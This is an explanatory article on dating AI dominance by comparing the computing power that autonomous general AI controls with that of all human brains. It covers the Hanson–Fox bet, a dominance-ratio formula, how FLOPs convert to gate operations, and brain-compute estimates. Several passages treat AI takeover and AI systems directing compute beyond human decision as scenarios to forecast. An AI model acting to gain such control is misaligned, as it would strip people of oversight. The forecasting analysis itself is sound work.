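# Defining AI dominance by comparing machine computing power with human brains

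## The criterion and the terms it uses

One way to date the point at which artificial intelligence (AI) becomes dominant over people is to compare computing power. By this criterion, AI becomes dominant when non-biological general intelligence first controls more computing power than the brains of all ordinary humans supply, both measured in gate operations per second. A gate operation is a single output from one logic gate, a tiny circuit that computes AND, NOT or a similar function. Non-biological general intelligence means any artificial system with a human-like breadth of ability, including brain emulations, which are computer models of particular brains detailed enough to behave as those brains would. Ordinary humans are living biological people.

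### Why a forecaster wants something to measure

Dating an AI takeover requires first deciding what to measure. The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan ran into this problem in a public debate about whether robots would come to dominate. By Caplan's account on Econlib (2016), the dictionary gave three senses of "dominate": to have control over something, to be its most important part, or to be much more powerful than one's rivals. Hanson used something like the second sense, and accepted that tractors therefore already dominate agriculture. He also denied that Mark Zuckerberg dominates Facebook. Caplan thought Hanson's definition was absurdly weak, so the two could disagree about whether robots had come to dominate even if they agreed about what had happened.

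People who bet on such questions must first agree on the wording, and they have done this in several ways. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky bet Caplan that AI would end the world, on terms that Caplan posted on Econlib (2017). Caplan wins if humans who have not become computer uploads still walk the Earth's surface. Anybody can check that condition, but it covers only extinction. *Self-Embedded Agent's Shortform*, by the pseudonymous Self-Embedded Agent, describes a bet with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo of $1,000 now against an inflation-adjusted $1,100 if there is no artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2030, with the verdict left to a named arbiter's discretion. That works for two people who trust the arbiter, but it gives an outsider nothing to extrapolate.

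Others prefer public records. The writer Freddie deBoer, whom Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, offered a wager that the economy would stay basically normal through February 2029, as measured by unemployment, output, wages and inequality. He chose these measures because undefined words like AGI let people change the criterion later. Caplan, again on Econlib in July 2017, proposed a legal test: no country of more than 10 million people will give an AI the right to quit its job. These tests can be checked too, but a recession unrelated to AI can raise unemployment, and a machine could hold a great deal of power without legal rights.

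Computing power is attractive by comparison because it is a physical quantity with a historical record. A forecaster can estimate its current level, fit a trend and project the year it will reach a given threshold. This does not show that computing power tracks dominance in any of Caplan's three senses, and the criterion needs several adjustments before that question is worth asking.

### The bet behind the criterion

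The earliest published statement of the criterion appears to be another bet. Hanson and Joshua Fox bet on which kind of AGI would dominate first, once some kind dominated humans. Hanson chose brain emulations, because adapting an existing intricate system is usually far cheaper than building a new one, and Fox chose every other kind. Fox announced the same terms in *Bets on an Extreme Future*. Hanson's post has an addition dated 16 August, and Fox mentioned "a related bet" with Hanson in a comment under Caplan's July 2017 post. If he meant this bet, they had settled the terms by August 2016 at the latest.

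Hanson and Fox's bet settles when non-biological general intelligence (AGI) of human level or higher first controls more computing power than ordinary biological humans do. They chose gate operations per second as the unit and noted that human brains have equivalents in that unit. The control must be routine and exercised "relatively-directly". Fox pays if emulation-based systems hold more of the AGI side's computing power at that moment, and Hanson pays if other systems hold more. The stake is the value at settlement of $3,000 invested in a fund like the S&P 500 when they made the bet.

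Hanson and Fox gave no year and no figure for the brain's computing power. They needed neither, because the criterion only determined when the bet would come due, and the bet was about what kind of machine would be dominant. Anyone who wants to derive a date from the criterion has to supply the numbers.

They also listed the conditions that would void the bet, which are a good guide to the criterion's weak points. The bet lapses if it becomes too hard to say whether a capable system is general or human-level, whether it derives from emulations, which devices contain computing power, or which devices control which others. The emulation condition matters only for deciding the winner, but each of the others corresponds to a term that any formula for the criterion must contain.

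The wording is ambiguous about what counts on the human side. Hanson and Fox compared what AGI controls with what humans control, which, read literally, includes laptops, phones and data centres as well as human brains. The narrower version compares the machines with brains alone, and is easier to compute and easier for the machines to pass. LessWrong's *Bets registry* gives a third version, informally summarising the condition as the time when non-biological general intelligence has most of the computing power. That is a higher bar whenever some computing power belongs to neither party, for example a botnet that runs on its own without being generally intelligent.

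### The formula

The narrower version, with brains alone on the human side, comes down to one ratio:

R = Σ (C × u × g × c × w) ÷ (N × B)

R is the dominance ratio, and AI counts as dominant when R is above 1. The crossover date is the date on which R first exceeds 1. The sign Σ means that one works out the product for each machine, or each group of similar machines, and adds up the results. The symbols stand for the following:

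- C is installed computing power, the gate operations per second that a machine could perform at full load.
- u is utilisation, the share of C that does useful work at a given time.
- g is the share of that useful work that consists of running general intelligence, as opposed to streaming video or processing payments.
- c is the share of the general-intelligence work whose use those systems decide for themselves, with no human deciding it for them.
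- w is the efficiency weight, a factor that discounts or raises a machine's operations according to how much thinking they yield.
- N is the number of ordinary humans.
- B is the brain estimate, the gate operations per second that a forecaster assigns to one human brain.

Each of u, g and c is a fraction of what remains after the previous factor, so they can be multiplied together. Because none can exceed 1, they cannot raise the machine total. The weight w can raise or lower it. Hanson and Fox used no such weight, so they count an operation in an inefficient program as much as one in an efficient program.

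A brain-equivalent is an amount of machine computing power equal to one B. It is a unit of quantity, like horsepower, and does not imply that the hardware thinks like a person.

B is the least certain number in the formula. In *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, Aguirre (2019) asked users of the forecasting platform Metaculus how much computing power replicating human mental capability would turn out to need, in floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on numbers with a movable decimal point) per second, or FLOP/s. The community prediction, drawn from 126 forecasters, had a median of 1.6 × 10^17, and its middle half ran from about 3.5 × 10^14 to 5.4 × 10^19, a factor of roughly 150,000.

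Exponential growth reduces the effect of this spread on the crossover date. If, purely for illustration, the numerator doubled every year, a tenfold error in B would move the date by log₂ 10, or 3.3 years, and the whole gap between the forecasters' quartiles would move it by about 17 years. That range is wide but still informative. Uncertainty about the control share c is a bigger problem. While c is zero, R is zero however many data centres exist, and c need not rise smoothly. It could stay near zero for decades, or jump within a year if people handed over the decisions, and chip production figures would not show either outcome.

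The choice of B also affects how w should be set. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a study that drew on more than 30 experts and four methods to estimate the FLOP/s *sufficient* to match what a brain can do. This may be fewer than the operations the brain actually performs. A forecaster who uses such a figure for B has therefore already allowed for some efficient software. Raising w because machines think more efficiently than neurons would then count the same efficiency gain twice.

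### A toy case

Suppose a town has 1,000 people and B is 10^17 gate operations per second. The town's brains supply 10^20 operations per second, or 1,000 brain-equivalents. Its AI data centre has an installed computing power of 8 × 10^20 operations per second, or 8,000 brain-equivalents, and the ordinary computers in its offices and homes add another 2,000.

The data centre does useful work half the time (u = 0.5). Half of that work is running general intelligence (g = 0.5), and the systems themselves decide how to use a fifth of it (c = 0.2), while people assign the rest. The software gets half as much thinking from each operation as a brain does (w = 0.5). The ordinary computers are busy a tenth of the time and run no general intelligence, so g = 0.

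| Factors applied so far | AI data centre (brain-equivalents) | Other computers (brain-equivalents) | Ratio to the town's brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| C × u | 4,000 | 200 | 4.2 |
| C × u × g | 2,000 | 0 | 2 |
| C × u × g × c | 400 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C × u × g × c × w | 200 | 0 | 0.2 |

On raw counts, the machines have ten times the computing power of the townspeople. When every factor is applied to the same hardware, R falls to 0.2, which means the townspeople have five times the computing power of the machines.

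The control share decides the result here, since it lowers the ratio from 2 to 0.4. But the result also depends on w. If the software got five times as much thinking out of each operation as a brain does, instead of half as much, R would be 2, and the machines would have passed the threshold with 400 brain-equivalents under their control. Any w above 2.5 would be enough to pass it.

The literal reading of the Hanson–Fox terms gives another answer. It leaves out w, as they did, and counts only the operations in use. The AI systems control 400 brain-equivalents. The people have their own 1,000 plus the 3,800 that machines perform at their direction, for a total of 4,800, or twelve times the AI total. If the AI systems took over every operation that runs general intelligence, they would control 2,000 brain-equivalents. That is twice what the town's brains supply, but the people would still be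 ahead with 3,200. Counting only brains on the human side, or also the machines people direct, can therefore change the answer, so a forecast of a crossover date is incomplete unless it says which count it uses.

### Earlier and neighbouring comparisons

People were comparing computers with brains long before the bet. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, treated the brain as a computing machine in *The Computer and the Brain*, an unfinished book published in 1958, after his death. He described how the brain differed from the computers of his day in processing speed and in how much it does in parallel. People still compare the two on speed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times.

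Speed alone is a poor guide to total computing power. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a leading language model of the time needed 10^11 to 10^12 floating-point operations per token (a word or piece of a word). A brain, at the post's figure of about 10^15 FLOP/s, could therefore run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. The post recommends comparing throughput instead, meaning operations per second summed over everything that runs in parallel. R is a measure of throughput.

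Later writers made estimates for a single brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up from the retina, whose processing he put at a billion operations per second, according to Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil asked when the processing power to simulate a brain would cost $1,000, a measure that Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?* criticises for its reliance on price. The price for one brain can show when an individual could afford such a machine, but not how many people will build. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil also compared totals, and expected non-biological intelligence to far exceed all human intelligence by 2045. That prediction is close to R > 1, but it concerns how much machine intelligence exists, not who directs it.

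R differs in the same way from the closest recent measure, which Sharma (2026) proposes in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*. Sharma multiplies a civilisation's power supply by the fraction it uses for computing and by the operations it gets per joule, then divides by the rate of one brain. For a civilisation with 10^16 watts, 1% of it for computing, 10^12 operations per joule and 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, this gives 10^10 brain-equivalents, slightly more than the human population of 8.1 billion. Sharma presents such results as upper limits on capacity, notes that most data-centre computing today is not recognisable as cognition, and concedes that the scale does not cover who gets access. Of the terms in R, Sharma's measure includes C and something like u, but not g or c.

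Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* counts workers rather than operations. It considers an AI that can do anything a person working remotely could do, and estimates that the computing power used to create the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Counting copies removes the need for the efficiency weight, because each copy is assumed to do a person's work. However, it requires knowing how much computing power it takes to run a system that nobody had built when the estimate was made.

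Most of these figures are in FLOP/s, while Hanson and Fox use gate operations. A single floating-point operation requires many gate operations, so using one unit for the brain estimate and the other for the machine total would make R wrong by a factor equal to the number of gate operations per floating-point operation.

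## What a gate operation is and how to convert other units into it

The number of gate operations a FLOP needs depends on how gates do arithmetic. A logic gate takes one or more bits (0s and 1s) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. A NAND gate outputs the opposite of AND, and engineers can build every other gate from NANDs.

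### From gates to a multiplier

Binary addition works from right to left, carrying a 1 whenever a column overflows. A full adder is the circuit for one column. It takes two digits and an incoming carry, and outputs a sum digit and a new carry. The usual design has five gates: two XORs produce the sum digit, two ANDs detect the two ways a carry can arise, and an OR combines them. The rightmost column has no incoming carry, so it needs only a half adder (one XOR and one AND). Adding two n-bit numbers therefore takes about 5n gate operations.

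A multiplier does long multiplication with the same parts. *Skybridge* (2014), a proposal for three-dimensional chips, simulates a 4-bit multiplier computing 3 × 7, or 0011 × 0111 in binary. Each row of the long multiplication is either a shifted copy of 3 or a row of zeros, and each digit can come from a single AND gate. The rows are 3, 6, 12 and 0, and the adders sum them to 21.

Multiplying two n-bit numbers produces n rows of n digits, which takes n² AND gates. Summing the rows takes n − 1 additions of about n columns each, or roughly n² full adders. At 5 gates per full adder, that adds 5n² gates, for a total of about 6n² gate operations. An exact count of the textbook layout, which has n(n − 2) full adders and n half adders, gives 6n² − 8n. At 4 bits that is 64 gates instead of 96, but at 53 bits the difference is under 3%.

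Energy figures support the square law. *Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models* (Luo and Sun, 2024) cites estimates from Horowitz of 0.2 picojoules for an 8-bit integer multiplication and 3.1 picojoules for a 32-bit one. Quadrupling the width therefore multiplies the energy by 15.5, close to the factor of 16 expected under the square law.

The rule applies to the textbook circuit, but engineers also have other designs. *An efficient floating point multiplier design for high speed applications* (2019) uses Karatsuba's algorithm, which replaces some multiplications with additions. Between 8 and 32 bits, the multiplier grew from 120 to 1,545 lookup tables (the programmable blocks used in place of gates on a reconfigurable chip), a factor of 13 instead of the 16 expected from the rule.

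The number of gates on a chip can also differ from the number of gate operations in a multiplication. *Formal Verification of an Iterative Low-Power x86 Floating-Point Multiplier with Redundant Feedback* (2011) describes a multiplier that handles 76-bit numbers with an array only 27 bits deep by reusing the array over several cycles. This saves chip area, but each gate operates several times per multiplication.

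### What one FLOP costs

A floating-point number has a sign, a significand (its digits) and an exponent, which sets the position of the point. To multiply two of them, a circuit adds the exponents, multiplies the significands and XORs the signs, as described in *Design and implementation of an out-of-order execution engine of floating-point arithmetic operations* (2021). Multiplying the significands takes most of the gates in the wider formats. *Combined Integer and Floating Point Multiplication Architecture(CIFM) for FPGAs* identifies the 24 × 24-bit significand multiplier as the main bottleneck in 32-bit arithmetic.

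The number in a format's name is its total width in bits, and the significand is shorter. FP64, the standard for scientific computing, has a 53-bit significand, so the rule gives about 16,900 gate operations per multiplication. FP32 has a 24-bit significand and needs about 3,500, FP16 has 11 bits and needs about 730, and FP4, which the newest AI chips support, has 2 bits and needs 24. One "FLOP" can therefore mean anything from 24 to about 16,900 gate operations, a 700-fold range. Assuming 100 gate operations per FLOP would be about right for 8-bit arithmetic but seven times too low for FP16.

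Luo and Sun's own estimate for an FP16 multiplication is 584 gates. The apparent agreement is partly luck. They counted each XOR as four NAND gates, which raises a full adder from 5 gates to 11, but their formula allows only 18 full adders for the significand, where the textbook array has 99. With all 99 adders and their XOR count, the significand alone would take about 1,270 gates. *Procrastination Is All You Need* (2024), a paper on circuits that keep running totals, puts a full adder at nine NAND gates. The choice of what counts as one gate therefore changes the answer by about a factor of two.

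For narrow formats, the rule gives only a minimum. Luo and Sun estimated that an 8-bit floating-point multiplication takes about 300 gate operations, where the rule gives 96 at most, because handling exponents and rounding takes nearly as many operations as in wider formats. (Their company, BitEnergy AI, is seeking a patent on a less computationally demanding substitute for multiplication, so it benefits from a high estimate.) Additions also account for a larger share of the gate operations in narrow formats. Chipmakers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two FLOPs, and AI chips often add in a wider format than they multiply in. A plain 24-bit adder takes 120 gate operations, five times as many as the rule gives for an FP4 multiplication.

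### Checking the rule against real chips

One can also start from a finished chip and work backwards:

gate operations per FLOP = (transistors ÷ 4) × clock rate × switching fraction ÷ FLOP/s

The 4 is the number of transistors in a two-input NAND gate in standard chip technology. The switching fraction is the share of gates whose outputs change in a clock cycle. *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay on the physical limits of brains and computers, assumes that about half of a graphics chip's transistors switch per cycle, and the calculation below uses that figure.

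The H100, an AI chip from NVIDIA (2022), has 80 billion transistors and 16,896 FP32 cores. Each core does two operations per cycle, so the 67 trillion FP32 FLOP/s on NVIDIA's later data sheet imply a clock rate of 1.98 GHz. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 GPU specs upgraded* gives the same rate. At four transistors per gate, the chip has 20 billion gates. If half of them switch each cycle, the chip performs about 2 × 10^19 gate operations per second.

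AMD's MI455X, launched in July 2026, has 320 billion transistors and a peak clock rate of 2.4 GHz, so the same calculation gives 9.6 × 10^19 gate operations per second.

The table divides those totals by each chip's best rate in each format. Both makers also advertise rates that rely on sparsity, a feature that doubles the nominal speed by skipping entries the software has set to zero. The table excludes these rates. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* confirms that the MI455X's FP4 rate does not rely on sparsity.

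| Format | 6n² rule | H100 | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 16,900 | 300,000 | 19,000,000 |
| FP32 | 3,500 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| FP16 | 730 | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| FP8 (4-bit significand) | 96 | 10,000 | 4,800 |
| FP4 | 24 | not supported | 2,400 |

The chip figures are far above the rule, by a factor of about 27 for FP16. Some of the gap comes from gates that do no arithmetic, such as those that fetch instructions and route data. Some comes from idle arithmetic units, since a chip running FP16 matrix multiplications makes little use of its FP64 hardware. Dividing the transistor count by four also treats memory cells as gates. NVIDIA's figure of 80 billion transistors is for the full design, which has 144 processing blocks, but this version of the H100 uses 132 of them.

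The switching fraction is the weakest input. Half is probably too high for a whole chip, because clock gating stops idle circuits from switching. At a tenth, the FP16 figure falls to about 4,000. The rule would match both chips for FP16 if about 2% of gates switched per cycle. A gate count also can't substitute for a switch count. In *Procrastination Is All You Need*, the FP16 circuit with the fewest gates has 1,285, and up to 209 outputs can change per cycle. Another design for the same job has 9,489 gates, but at most 85 outputs can change per cycle.

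The FP64 row shows most clearly why these figures should not be read as the number of gate operations an operation requires. AMD gave FP64 very little hardware, so the calculation divides the activity of the entire chip by the output of a small part of it. As a result, AMD's chip appears to use 65 times as many gate operations per FP64 FLOP as NVIDIA's.

Changes in number format also distort growth trends in FLOP/s. NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip has 336 billion transistors, 4.2 times as many as the H100. NVIDIA rates it at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16, about four times the H100's rate, and at 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP4, about 18 times the H100's rate in its fastest format. A forecaster who extrapolates the highest advertised FLOP/s would therefore mistake a move to lower-precision numbers for growth in hardware, an error that counting gate operations avoids.

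### Other units of computing power

Instructions per second was a common measure of computing speed before floating-point hardware became standard. It counts everything a processor does, including moving data and comparing values, which FLOP/s leaves out. But one instruction may copy a single number or multiply two blocks of numbers, so a chip that does more work per instruction can score lower even if it does more work overall. FLOP/s is a much better measure for arithmetic-heavy programs such as AI, as long as the number format is stated.

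Synaptic updates per second are closer to what happens in a brain. A synapse is a connection between two neurons, and an update is the effect of one signal passing through it. The unit reflects the structure of the network but doesn't specify how much computation an update involves. The count also depends on the simulation method. If each neuron fires once a second, a program that acts only when a signal arrives performs one update per synapse per second, while a program that recalculates every synapse each millisecond performs 1,000.

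Bit erasures are the only one of these units with a physical definition. An AND gate turns two bits into one, so the output does not always determine the inputs, and the lost information must leave the circuit as heat. The Landauer limit is the minimum heat per erased bit, in neurons as well as transistors. Real devices give off far more. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a 2021 graphics chip uses about 100 watts for switching that would theoretically need only about 1 watt, so inferring erasures from heat would overcount the switches a hundredfold. Counting erasures can also understate the computation done, because reversible circuits can in principle compute the same results while erasing almost nothing.

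None of these units directly measures memory traffic, which is a serious omission. NVIDIA describes text generation on Rubin as limited by memory rather than arithmetic. The chip can read up to 22 trillion bytes a second, or 44 trillion FP4 numbers. When it generates text for a single user, it uses each number it reads for one multiplication and one addition per token. That comes to 88 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.25% of its FP4 rating. Operators get much closer to the rating by serving many users with each read.

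The problem is worse for a network the size of a brain. According to *Brain Efficiency*, a single 2021 graphics chip could do the arithmetic for such a network at the brain's slow pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Moving all the connection strengths three centimetres from memory to processor 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts. The brain runs on about 10 watts and stores each connection strength in the synapse that uses it. Traversed edges per second measures how fast a system passes messages through a network, so it accounts for data movement more directly.

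### A brain has no gates to count

An engineer with the design files could count the gates in an H100 and simulate how often each one switches. Nobody could do this for a brain, because it has no gates. In Hanson and Fox's terms, the brain equivalent can only be the gate operations of an imagined circuit that does the same job, and they did not say which circuit.

The number of gate operations in a synaptic update depends on how the incoming signal carries information. *Brain Efficiency* treats an update as roughly one multiplication, or at most a handful of operations, with up to about 8 bits of precision. If the signal is simply on or off, a purpose-built circuit only has to add the synapse's strength to a running total whenever a signal arrives. Eight AND gates and eight full adders can do that in 48 gate operations. If the timing of the signals carries a graded value, the circuit needs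 a true 8-bit multiplier, which takes about 400 gate operations.

On an H100, the same update takes one FP16 multiplication and addition, or about 40,000 gate operations by the whole-chip count above. A real simulation can take far more. In 2013, researchers used Japan's K computer to simulate 10.4 trillion synapses, and one second of activity took 40 minutes to reproduce. Neurons fired 4.4 times a second on average, which makes about 4.6 × 10^13 updates. At roughly 10^16 FLOP/s, the machine could have done half a million FLOPs for each update. Even at the rule's 16,900 gate operations per FP64 FLOP, that is about 9 billion gate operations per update. Much of this capacity probably went unused while processors waited for data, but the simulation still required that machine.

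So the same event can count as 48 gate operations or 9 billion, even when people agree on the biology. Counting the brain's physical parts does not resolve this. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that an 8-bit analog multiplication takes about 100,000 charge carriers, but someone would still have to decide how many carriers equal one gate.

Counting the gate operations in the smallest possible circuit would leave out the waste in any particular machine, but nobody knows what that circuit is. Engineers keep finding smaller circuits even for multiplication, and a program may not need exact multiplication at all. Luo and Sun replaced the multiplications in the attention step (which relates the words of a text to one another) of several language models with a method based on addition. By their count, this cut an FP16 multiplication from 584 gate operations to 256, and the models lost an average of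 0.07% on language reasoning tests. Since the minimum is unclear even for a program whose every line can be inspected, any figure for a brain is at best an upper bound on the minimum.

Using an existing chip as the reference gives a measurable number, but that number changes with the chip and the software. B would then fall whenever somebody wrote a better simulator, even though brains had not changed.

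For a forecast, using the same convention for machines and brains matters more than which convention is chosen. If B is first estimated as the FLOP/s that a simulation would need, and the machine total is in FLOP/s of the same format, the number of gate operations per FLOP multiplies both the top and bottom of R and cancels, so the forecaster can leave both numbers in FLOP/s. Counting machines at 20,000 gate operations per FP16 FLOP (for the hardware as built) but brains at 730 (for what the arithmetic requires) would make R about 27 times too high. If machine computing power doubled every year, that would make the forecast crossover date nearly five years too early.

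## How many operations per second a human brain performs

Published estimates for one human brain range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. They differ mostly because people were estimating different things: how many operations a brain performs, how many a machine would need to match it, or how many a machine would need to simulate it. Disagreement about biology explains some of the range too.

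### Doing, matching and simulating

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes uses the analogy of a laptop doing the job of a pocket calculator. The laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which takes a few clock cycles. Or it can simulate the calculator's chip, tracking how thousands of transistors and wires affect one another, and reach the same product far more slowly. Byrnes also gives a real example, the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that generally ran at 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs played its games well enough, but a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful copy struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC.

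The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on the level of detail. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations, 10^18 for a network of individual firing neurons, 10^25 for a model that includes the cells' metabolism, and 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith remarks that the 10^18 figure doesn't fit Sandberg and Bostrom's method, which would multiply 10^15 components by 10 FLOPs and 1,000 time steps a second to give 10^19. Most participants at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation expected the necessary detail to lie somewhere between firing neurons and metabolism, but they were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

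Hanson and Fox's criterion, read literally, compares the computing power that each side has, so it concerns what the brain does. But a brain has no logic gates to count, and the computing power needed to simulate one is a poor substitute, because a forecaster could raise the estimate for humanity by 28 orders of magnitude just by choosing a finer simulation, with no change in any brain. The usable quantity is therefore the number of operations per second that suffice to do what a person's brain does, at the same speed, by any method.

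In his Open Philanthropy study of how much computing power would match a human brain, Carlsmith explains the limits of his estimates by comparing the problem to building a bridge when you know of only one existing bridge. If that bridge is brick, you can count the bricks and learn that this many is enough, but you don't learn the smallest number that would work. If it is steel, no particular number of bricks is "equivalent" to it. Someone who asks for the FLOP/s equivalent of a brain might want the lowest FLOP/s at which a machine could do the same tasks, the lowest at which it could do them in a brain-like way, or the lowest that engineers could realistically achieve. Carlsmith therefore looked for FLOP/s figures large enough to do the brain's tasks, assuming the right software and enough memory.

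### The synapse count

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which assumes that a process inside a cell matters to behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals accurately can leave out everything else in the cell. The main calculation needs three inputs: the number of synapses, how often a signal reaches each one, and how many FLOPs it takes to compute the signal's effect.

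The brain has about 86 billion neurons, which Carlsmith rounds to 10^11. At 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, that makes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Byrnes thinks 10^14 is a much better guess. He says the higher figure comes partly from assuming every neuron has as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The research group AI Impacts uses 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 in *Brain performance in TEPS*.

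Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but Carlsmith puts the average at 0.1 to 1. The best evidence for this comes from the brain's energy use. Lennie (2003) calculated how much energy each spike (the electrical pulse a neuron fires) uses, and estimated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes a second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings often give higher rates, but they tend to detect the more active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire.

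Many older estimates assumed much faster firing. Bostrom (1998) multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10^17 operations per second. With one signal a second, the same calculation gives 2.5 × 10^15.

For the effect of a signal, the simplest model gives each synapse a strength, and an arriving spike adds that strength to the voltage of the receiving neuron. That is one addition, or one FLOP. Sarpeshkar (2010) allows 40 FLOPs to capture how the synapse's ion channels open and close over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith uses 100 as his high end, to leave room for other complications. Multiplying the three inputs gives:

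low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 signals per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

high: 10^15 synapses × 1 signal per second × 100 FLOPs = 10^17 FLOP/s

The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is 10^15. The calculation counts no operations for a synapse while no signal is arriving. A program that had to update every synapse every millisecond would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and its total FLOPs per second would be that number multiplied by the FLOPs in each update.

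### Dendrites, learning and chemistry

The synapse count leaves out the computation by which a neuron combines its inputs and either fires or doesn't. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but simulators usually update each neuron at every time step, often 1,000 or more times a second, while a synapse receives a signal at most once a second. The numbers of neuron updates and synaptic signals are therefore roughly equal, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of neuron model.

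| Model of one neuron | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model of a firing neuron | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the ion currents, ignoring the cell's shape | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep network by Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) | 10^7 | 1 ms | 10^21 |

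Carlsmith thinks that running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for every neuron would be more than enough, so he estimates 10^13 to 10^17 for this step too. The last row is the best evidence against this. Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a very detailed model of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. Nearly all the difficulty came from one type of receptor on the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its signals. When they removed that receptor's currents from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

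The result is striking, but it concerns simulation. The seven-layer network reproduces a neuron's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond, and nobody knows whether thinking depends on that precision. Beniaguev and colleagues also say that a smaller network might work as well. They proposed teaching a single cortical neuron to recognise handwritten digits, a test directly relevant to matching the brain's abilities. If the neuron could learn this, neurons would be far more capable than the simple models imply. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that one could.

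Another argument is that dendrites can't add much computation. Suppose a neuron sums 1,000 inputs and passes the total through one non-linear function (one whose output isn't simply proportional to its input). At 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for the function, this takes 1,010 FLOPs. If the inputs are instead split among ten branches, each with its own non-linear function, and the results are combined in the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. A dendritic tree can't have more such branches than inputs, so under these assumptions the increase never exceeds a factor of about 11.

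Carlsmith points out a gap in the argument, which assumes that the program already performs operations for every input at every step. If synapses require operations only when a signal arrives but the program evaluates the branches every millisecond, a few hundred branches per neuron could raise the total a hundredfold or more. He considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how neurons fire.

The compute needed for learning is just as uncertain, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Most of the candidate rules need little compute. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. The gradient methods used to train AI roughly double the compute needed to run a network. Some changes are also rare. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines (the small bumps on which many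 synapses sit) appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 FLOPs per signal would cover learning as well. The estimate might need to be higher if, as the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him, the brain adjusts its ion channels, which far outnumber synapses.

Chemical signalling affects what people do, but it probably adds little to an estimate that already covers 10^13 or more events a second. Neuropeptides, which are signalling molecules that spread through the space between cells, act slowly and affect whole groups of neurons. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. Glia, the brain's other main class of cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy. Even if a glial cell needed as many FLOPs as a neuron, the total would at most double.

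### Scaling up from a part of the brain

Another approach is to estimate the computing power needed to replicate a part of the brain whose function computers can already perform, then scale up to the whole brain. Moravec used the retina. He assumed that its function is to detect edges and motion, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. A million detections ten times a second would therefore take 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions a second.

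Both steps are open to challenge. The retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear. Carlsmith estimates in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), his summary of the study, that recent neural networks built to predict the retina's output would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone. The factor for scaling up from retina to brain ranges from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. Scaling up Moravec's estimate for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, and scaling up the neural network estimate gives 10^16 to 10^20.

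Those ranges differ mostly because of what each approach left out. Moravec counted the operations for only two of the retina's tasks. The networks reproduce more of its behaviour, but they may use far more arithmetic than the job requires, and Carlsmith is very unsure how they would scale to a million output cells. He treats the network estimates as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

Carlsmith also compared the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network that takes about 10^9 FLOPs to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The network is not as good as a person, and in his middle case he assumes that closing the gap would take 100 times as much computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s. He also assumes that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing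 10^12 by that share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His estimates with other inputs range from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and he describes the inputs as "very made-up".

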